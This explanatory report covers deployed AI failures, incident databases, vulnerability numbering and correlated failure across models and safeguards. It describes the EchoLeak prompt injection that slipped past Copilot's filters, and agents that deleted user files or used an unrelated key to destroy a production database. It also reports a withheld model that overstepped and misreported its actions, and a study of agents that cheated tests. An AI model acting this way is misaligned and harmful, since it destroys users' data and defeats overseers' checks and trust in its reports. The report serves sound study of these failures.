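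Microsoft had foreseen this kind of attack. It used a classifier, a separate model that tries to recognize injected instructions, and it removed suspicious links. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack combined several tricks to get past these defenses. Each defense may have worked well enough against the attacks its designers tried. In the same way, KataGo came to beat the old versions of the ring attack but lost to new ones.

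Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalized its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published their findings on June 11. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and told customers they didn't need to do anything, because it had made the repair on its own servers. The repair still took three to five months. OpenAI could undo its flattering update in a day by restoring the previous version, but Microsoft had no earlier version of Copilot known to be safe from such attacks. The fix closed this route without settling whether anyone can remove the underlying weakness.

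Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had obtained sensitive data. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* also reports no evidence of malicious use. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that no theft occurred, because victims of a zero-click theft have nothing to notice. The reliability of Microsoft's statement therefore depends on the records the company searched, which outsiders can't search.

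### Agents that deleted their users' data

An AI agent may act on a bad answer before the user has a chance to reject it. In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files while working in Codex. One developer lost nearly everything on a Mac, according to Techzine. The OECD's automatically written summary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), also mentions deleted databases and notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand.

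In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained why the model had deleted users' personal folders. The model tried to point HOME, the setting that gives the personal folder's location, at a temporary folder, but mistakenly deleted the personal folder instead. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computer without turning on the sandbox, which confines the agent to a limited area, or an automatic review that rejects dangerous actions.

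Sottiaux called the deletions an "honest mistake" by the model and said that OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports. The company planned to change the model's instructions, steer users toward safer settings and add further safeguards, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. It also promised a post-mortem within days, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports. Sottiaux said that such deletions happen "extremely rarely", but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a rate without knowing the number of sessions in full-access mode. Some users who lost files may also have blamed themselves and not reported the loss.

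Another deletion, on April 24, 2026, is better documented, although the first-hand accounts come from a customer and a hosting company rather than from the developer of the agent or the model. The customer, PocketOS, makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when its login details failed. It searched for another key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database along with its backups.

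The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of those customers. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the database and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records and emails. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered all the data.

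When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of a past action without any record of what produced it.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab focuses more on what the model could reach than on the model itself. Anyone who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, Abdelwahab writes, but a program that sent the same command directly deleted the volume immediately. Crane and Railway agree that the key in this incident allowed far more than its owner needed. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do, while Abdelwahab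 says that narrower keys existed but that the process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct commands and to the deletion of backups, which gives a person time to reverse an agent's mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. One reason was that the model overstepped in a similar way. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had done, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. It was also less likely than its predecessors to give up on a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping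 an agent within its task and making it persist when it meets an obstacle. By holding the model back, OpenAI kept the promise it had made after the flattering update of 2025 to block releases over deceptive behavior.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What caused it | Checks it passed | Who noticed | How long it lasted | Published extent | How the company undid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
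| GPT-4o flattery | Combined training changes | Standard tests, user trial | Some testers before release; users and OpenAI after it | About 4 days | None | Return to the previous version |
| Goblins | Reward for a playful style | No test raised an alarm | Users and staff | From November 2025 or earlier into 2026 | "Goblin" up 175% after GPT-5.1 | Reward removed; GPT-5.5 instructed to avoid it |
| Claude serving faults | Routing, a wrong setting, a compiler flaw | Benchmarks, small trial groups | Users | August 5 to mid-September 2025 | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | New routing; changes reversed |
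| Claude Code | Three product changes | Code reviews, tests, staff use | Users | March 4 to April 20, 2026 | None | Two changes reversed, one bug fixed |
| EchoLeak | Instructions hidden in an email | Filters against such attacks | Aim Labs | 3 to 5 months from report to fix | No known victims | Fix on Microsoft's servers |
| GPT-5.6 deletions | Mistake with the HOME setting | Not given | Users | Reported in July 2026 | "A handful" of reports | More safeguards planned |
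| PocketOS deletion | Agent with an overly powerful key | Not given | The customer | 30-hour outage | One company and its clients | Railway recovered the data |

Users noticed most of these failures before the company understood them, even though the company had the logs. Many people who use a product for their daily work will notice changes that benchmarks don't measure. But they are bad at finding the cause, and a company constantly receives complaints about its models, even when nothing is wrong.

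### What companies leave out

The accounts are fairly credible where they embarrass the company. OpenAI had no obvious reason to make up its account of overruling testers who had doubts, and Anthropic gained little by admitting that its reviews had missed a simple bug. Claims that protect a company deserve more caution. For example, Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of high demand, which may well be true, but customers can't inspect the servers to check.

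Before its post-mortem, Anthropic told users that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, in a notice that Willison (2025) reproduced. The later figures of 16 percent in the worst hour and 30 percent of Claude Code users give a very different impression, though they are consistent with the notice because the share was small for most of the month. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company declared the problem resolved on September 17. Readers of the notice had to wait until then for the details. The 2026 account of Claude Code doesn't give the number of affected users.

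Companies also decide which failures to write about. OpenAI and Anthropic published explanations after many users had complained in public. Microsoft publicly described EchoLeak in a single sentence, and most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from the people who found it. A company is under no pressure to publish anything about a failure that affects few people or that users don't recognize. If a model gave slightly worse advice about pensions for a year, its users might never compare the answers they got, and the developer might never learn of the problem or might fix it without comment.

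The number of post-mortems a company publishes is a poor measure of how reliable its models are. A company that publishes five may have more failures than one that publishes none, or it may only be more candid. Anthropic has described six faults in two reports, in enough detail for other engineers to check their own systems for the same mistakes. Those disclosures would lower its place in a ranking by published failures.

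## Incident databases, vulnerability records and surveys

Companies choose which of their failures to write about, so outside organizations collect cases from news articles, court filings and other public documents. A separate system, older than today's AI products, assigns identification numbers to software flaws, whether or not they have harmed anyone.

### How two databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a document to the AI Incident Database, a public archive, and its editors decide whether the document describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. The harm must also be one that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the system. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented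 the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't.

The AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event under one incident number. Its editors don't check every claim themselves, which is why many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". In mid-November 2026 the highest number on its home page was 1828. The database may hold slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

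The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and mostly automated monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could.
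3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model writes a title and summary, compares the event with similar ones already in the monitor, and decides whether to merge them.

On December 5, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,660 entries, nearly 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database. It had about 18,935 on November 10, so it had grown by about 29 entries a day. Much of the difference in size comes from the databases' rules for inclusion. The monitor's latest hazards included a warning by the investor Jaan Tallinn that unregulated AI could cause human extinction, and an appeal to the US Congress by Bill Gates. Neither is a specific event in which a system harmed or nearly harmed someone, so neither would pass the five questions.

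Those questions also exclude many serious flaws. For example, the AI Incident Database classifies research on altered stop signs that fool image-recognition systems as an "issue" rather than an incident, because nobody has yet exploited the vulnerability. EchoLeak, which had no known victims, would presumably be an issue too. So would the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, because Atherton and McGregor classify studies as issues if they report a pattern without identifying individual cases. The incident count therefore leaves out some of the best evidence about failures in use.

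### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 brought more reports than all of 2024 (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The growth has continued, and the editors added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026), compared with 101 from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*).

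It would be easy to conclude that AI systems are becoming more dangerous to use. But the number of entries depends on four things:

entries = uses × harmful events per use × share of events recorded × entries per recorded event

The databases give only the number on the left. In the made-up example below, a tenth of harmful events are recorded, each in a single entry.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
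| Uses | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Harmful events per million uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Entries | 100 | 200 |

Suppose people use a system four times as often in its second year, while the risk of each use halves. Harmful incidents would double, say from 1,000 to 2,000, and a database that recorded 10 percent of them each year would go from 100 entries to 200. If journalists also became more interested in AI, and the recorded share rose to 20 percent in the second year, there would be 400 entries. The increase in the number of people harmed matters to a regulator or a hospital, but someone deciding whether to use the system needs to know the risk of each use.

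AI incident counts lack a measure of use comparable to aviation's passenger miles. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* notes that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. As a substitute, the OECD divides AI incidents by all AI-related events in the news. In a conference talk in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were increasing but their share was stable, while according to the monitor's page in December, the share had fallen. Using this share corrects for growth in press coverage of AI, but a month with many articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower it, even if no system had become safer.

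Dependence on the press skews incident databases in other ways. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only some incidents. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news outlets emphasize social, economic and environmental risks and pay less attention to risks from people's interactions with AI, and that the emphasis varies by country.

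An editor's interests can affect which incidents are recorded as much as a journalist's. About 15 of the 148 entries from the summer of 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backward through the local press. The same batch includes a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in February 2023. A three-year gap between an event and its entry may only mean that an editor was catching up on old reports, so it can't be used as a latent period. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years also change as editors add old cases.

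One event can also produce several entries. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says that later articles will probably become a separate event. A lawsuit filed six months after a crash could therefore appear as a new incident. On December 4, 2026, the OECD had two entries about the same fall in the price of bitcoin, which investors' fears about AI and encryption had set off. The AI Incident Database has the opposite problem, because one entry can cover many harmed people. For example, it has a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

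Many entries don't involve a failure. Of the 148 from the summer of 2026, 64 are in Atherton's groups for scams, political influence operations and sexual imagery. In most of these, someone deliberately used AI to deceive or abuse people, and the software did what its user wanted. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, according to Booth, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. A total that combines all of these is a poor measure of the number of unanticipated failures, let alone their rate.

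### Numbers for flaws

Security teams track flaws in ordinary software through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a system that gives each publicly recorded vulnerability, such as EchoLeak, its own number. The nonprofit MITRE leads the program and lets other organizations, including software companies, assign numbers. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) reports about 120 such organizations and 140,000 recorded vulnerabilities as of August 2020.

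A CVE number normally refers to a flaw in a particular product, such as version 2.2.31 of a web server. Every computer running that version has the flaw, so a company can scan its computers for the version of each program and look up which numbered flaws those versions have. The Common Weakness Enumeration is a separate list that covers general kinds of mistake, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

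Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. Programming errors in machine-learning software already receive them, but for flaws that come from training, it isn't obvious what the number should be attached to.

A vulnerability number for each trained model would be the most useful to a customer, who could check whether a product contains that model. But retrained and fine-tuned copies are hard to track, and someone would have to test each one to see whether the number applied. The 50 image networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained on the same data differed in how they handled pixelated pictures, so a flaw in one version of a model may be more or less serious in the next.

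Giving the training method its own number would avoid much of this testing. CVE's rules already allow this for communication protocols, the agreed formats that let devices exchange data. If there is no secure way to use a protocol, the flaw gets a single number that covers every product built on it. Spring and colleagues point out that this makes the protocol's designers responsible for the repair. A weakness in MD5, an algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files, also has a CVE number. Programmers could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, but the usual way of training an image classifier has no comparable replacement yet, and no standards body is responsible for that method.

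When US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE numbers. If adversarial examples in general had a CVE number, an agency might have to stop using every affected image classifier or ask for a permanent exception. Adding the whole class to the list of general weaknesses instead would avoid this problem, but wouldn't tell an agency which of its products were exposed.

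It is probably most practical to number each flaw at the narrowest level where somebody can repair it, and to link it to an entry for its class. Sinha and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement. EchoLeak, for example, has its own number because Microsoft could close that route into Copilot, while prompt injection remains as the class. Spring and colleagues added that a shared identifier would give researchers and the people who ran the products a common way to refer to a flaw. Researchers already knew a good deal about flaws in learning algorithms, but they had no clear way to reach those people.

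### Flaws between models

Vulnerability records for individual models would still not cover some flaws in finished products. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks developed with full access to machine-learning systems that had millions of users. The vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next received data it was not built to handle. Making each model more accurate did not fix such errors.

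Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system. A product that stops responding after several suspicious inputs can therefore make an attack much harder, even though the flaw remains. But the researchers considered crude attacks more likely in practice than carefully calculated adversarial examples, and just as hard to defend against.

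Outsiders seldom get this kind of access to a product, and a company may not want to publish what its own staff find. In April 2025 MITRE opened a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Confidentiality may bring in cases that never reach the press, but it also prevents the public from using the reports to count or compare failures.

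### What companies let people report

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined whether AI companies invite reports of flaws. They identified 264 distinct companies from nine AI-related product lists by the research firm Gartner. They searched each company's website, the main platforms that run bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and the standard file in which websites give a security contact.

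The researchers found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 companies, or 36 percent. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. Among the companies that supply the underlying models, only 8 percent lacked a channel and 48 percent mentioned AI flaws. Among companies selling data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68 percent had no channel.

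The researchers then recorded which AI flaws the policies accepted or excluded. The table gives the number of mentions for the most telling kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
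| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are too small for the difference between 9 and 10 acceptances to be meaningful, but the overall pattern is clear enough. Companies welcome reports of flaws that resemble traditional security breaches and are much less willing to accept reports about what a model says.

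Eight companies said that the flaws they excluded had no demonstrable effect on security, and seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Five said that such failures can't be reproduced reliably, and two said that they can't be patched. These reasons make sense for a program that pays for bugs, but many failures of language models are rare or can only be mitigated, so a rule that requires flaws to be reproducible and repairable will exclude reports of them.

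Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 entries from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the companies. Most of those incidents concerned harmful content, whereas the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. The comparison is a little unfair, because a bug bounty isn't meant to handle every complaint. Google sends reports of abuse to a separate program. Written policies are also an imperfect guide to what companies do, since a company may answer an emailed report without having a policy, or ignore it despite having a good one. At least 20 companies changed their AI-related rules in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025, so some of the figures have probably improved.

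### Recurring failures and hidden ones

Hallucination is among the best-documented failures in the incident records, though six of the seven policies that mention it exclude it. In the summer of 2026, 19 of the 148 new entries in Atherton's roundup concerned errors in court filings, policy documents, journalism and other formal records. Many involved invented quotations or citations. The entries name ChatGPT, Claude and the legal research tool Westlaw CoCounsel, and they come from American courts, an Indian tribunal and a South African government ministry. Some individual reports may be wrong, but together they are strong evidence that hallucination recurs in real work and isn't a defect of one company's product.

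Incident databases don't measure how often lawyers' AI tools invent a case. Courts are unusually good at exposing this failure, because filings are often public and the other side has a reason to check them. An invented citation in a private memo may never be noticed. Legal errors could therefore be prominent in these databases because they are common, because they are easy to catch, or both.

Statisticians sometimes estimate how many cases two lists have missed from the overlap between them. If one list has *a* cases, another has *b*, and *m* cases appear in both, the estimated total is

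*ab*/*m*

Suppose that one database has 100 incidents involving delivery robots, another has 80, and 40 are in both. The second database then contains 40 percent of the incidents in the first. If its 80 incidents are also 40 percent of all incidents, the total is 200. The two databases together contain 140, so about 60 are missing from both.

The method assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear in the other. Two databases that both draw on press reports violate this assumption, since a widely reported crash will probably be in both and an unreported one in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. A better estimate would need a list from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims or repair records.

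An incident database counts only incidents that somebody recognized, so it may leave out many patients whose sepsis alarm stayed silent. It also omits flaws that have not yet harmed anyone, however many products contain them. In 2016 such a database would have had no entry for Meltdown, although the flaw was already in most of the Intel processors in use.

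## How one flaw becomes a wide disruption

An incident database may have one entry each for a failure at a single bank and a failure that hits every bank on the same morning, though the public would barely notice the first. Whether every bank can fail at once depends largely on how many rely on the same system or component. Researchers call this shared reliance monoculture.

### The arithmetic of shared dependence

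Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a serious system failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

whatever the causes. If the causes are unrelated, the actual number will usually be between 4 and 16, and it will exceed 20 less than once in 500 years. If all the firms depend on one component and fail only when it fails, there will be no failures in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 failures in the remaining year. The average is still ten.

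Each firm's own risk is 1 percent in both cases, so no firm has a reason to avoid the shared component. A firm may have a good reason to choose it, since a popular product is often better tested. If the component halves each firm's risk, the expected number of failures falls to five, but all the firms now fail together about once in 200 years. This can leave the public worse off. When ten banks are down, people can pay with another bank's card, and the few engineers who know the system can help each bank in turn, but neither is possible when every bank is down.

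Most real cases lie between these extremes. If *n* firms each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two firms' failures is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

For the 1,000 firms, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 3.1 when failures are unrelated and 10.4 when the correlation between any two firms is only 0.01. Nobody could detect such a small correlation by comparing two firms' records, but its effect adds up over nearly half a million pairs of firms.

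Firms that share a flaw fail at the same time only when something triggers it everywhere at once, such as an update, a date, an unusual event or an attacker. Without a common trigger, if an assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 10 million, the failures at the firms that use it will be scattered over the year.

### Harm without a shock

The usual argument against monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every field has the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants, either with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and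 each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding applicant first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 percent of the time. When either is wrong, it ranks that applicant near the bottom. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| The firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
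|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 40 percent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant instead of 42 percent. The chance that either firm hires that applicant falls from 84 to 80 percent, because the firm that chooses last no longer adds an independent opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions.

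The loss in this example is small, and later theory suggests that such losses may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. That conclusion concerns the average quality of hiring and does not cover a sudden failure at every firm or the possibility that the same people bear all the errors.

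Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied how errors fall on the same people. They compared the share of people whom every system fails with the share one would expect if the systems' errors were unrelated:

observed share failed by all systems / product of the systems' failure rates

If three lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants and their errors are unrelated, all three will reject 1 good applicant in 1,000. If all three actually reject 20 in 1,000, that is 20 times the rate expected from unrelated errors. Each lender could still truthfully report 90 percent accuracy on good applicants, even though those 20 people couldn't get a loan from any of the three.

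Bommasani and colleagues expected this ratio to rise whenever systems share components. On three fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. Outcomes were more alike when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Two companies that build on the same model therefore don't necessarily have the same failures.

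### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying from different suppliers protects customers only if the suppliers' models fail on different inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. With three wrong options, chance alone would give 33 percent. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

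Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

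Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are tempting to people as well, and if the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on the true answer and the study will count that as a shared error. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Even so, bad questions alone are unlikely to explain agreement this far above chance.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only

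0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3 percent

of them would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been poorly qualified, and careful human recruiters would have turned them down too, so the gap overstates the harm. It does show that 20 firms using a mixture of models are far from giving an applicant 20 separate chances.

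The same problem affects the common practice of having one model check another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel carried about as much independent information as

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

judges. The denominator is the same correction for correlation as in the formula for the 1,000 firms. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item. No vote can rescue an item that every judge gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves the general version: a procedure that selects one of several models' answers can't be right more often than at least one of the models is. For the nine judges, that limit would be 94.9 percent.

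Choosing a checker from a different family of models helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open-weight models judge the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one model errs in 10 percent of cases and another in 5 percent, both err in 0.5 percent of cases when their errors are unrelated, and in as many as 5 percent when the errors overlap completely. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly,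 from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A company that uses a second model to check the first may therefore gain more by choosing a more accurate model than by choosing one from a different family.

### Safeguards that fail together

AI companies often respond to imperfect safeguards by using several at once, so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a simple calculation of what this can achieve. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, all fail together with probability

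0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

If several safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, and all fail under the same conditions, the chance that they all fail together is still 10 percent. A single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time would be more reliable.

The calculation no longer holds if even a rare condition can defeat every safeguard at once. Suppose the ten safeguards otherwise fail independently, but there is a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeats them all. The chance of total failure is then about 1 percent, a hundred million times the figure for independent safeguards. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change it.

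Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and judged which of seven failure modes could affect each one. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies train models today: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. They found that all three share five of these failure modes, including emergent misalignment and a model that only pretends to be aligned. Six of the seven techniques could fail because a model generalizes from its safety training in a dangerous way.

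Some combinations of techniques looked better. One pairs debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, with direct changes to a model's internal representations. These techniques have mostly different weaknesses, but both are still vulnerable to dangerous generalization, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

The two researchers acknowledge that these are their judgments about mostly hypothetical failures, not measured correlations. Their analysis is more useful for asking whether a set of safeguards might fail together than for estimating risk. For example, a company that adds a filter to a chatbot should ask whether both fail on the same inputs. If the filter was trained in a similar way on similar text, it probably will fail on some of the same inputs.

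### Cheating that spreads between agents

A failure can also pass from one system to another when they read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines agents that cheat on a task to pass an automatic check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code specially to satisfy the test, and to stop and report a problem they couldn't solve. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

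Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. Agents could still learn how to pass the test from rejected code. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then found a cheat in the record cheated anyway.

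Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could read the unlabeled code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the round after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

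The comparison of 44 with 2 percent probably overstates the effect of a neighbor's cheating. Neighbors worked on the same problem and read some of the same code, so a common influence could have led both to cheat. In a separate experiment, for instance, 14 percent of agents cheated after reading only honest code that had failed the test. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the shared record are better evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's.

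The cheating did not spread to the networks' other problem, where none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival. A team of different models might therefore slow the spread, but nobody can yet say reliably which models would do so. All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberate fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it remains unknown how often such a chain starts by itself in a company's own agents.

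### A security update that crashed 8.5 million computers

No failure of a learned model has yet stopped airlines and banks across a country, but failures of ordinary software have. Three recent software disruptions show how large the effects can be.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, to help the software recognize new attack techniques. The computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

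CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a mismatch in the software. The new file required Falcon to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have accessed. The mismatch had been in the product since February. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read it, and the flaw caused no problems in the company's tests or in several months of use. The new file then triggered it everywhere within about an hour.

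CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of those already crashing in a loop couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to restart many of them one at a time and delete the file by hand. The company had not released files of this kind in stages, but it has since started doing so.

### Old flaws in the software behind most websites

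PHP is a free programming language that runs on nearly 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers patched two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The flaws had existed for decades, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

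*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed in place because nobody could find a way to exploit them. In Aven's terms, the people responsible knew of a problem and judged it too unlikely to matter. That judgment may have been reasonable in 2024, but it became wrong when AI made it easier to work out a long and complicated attack.

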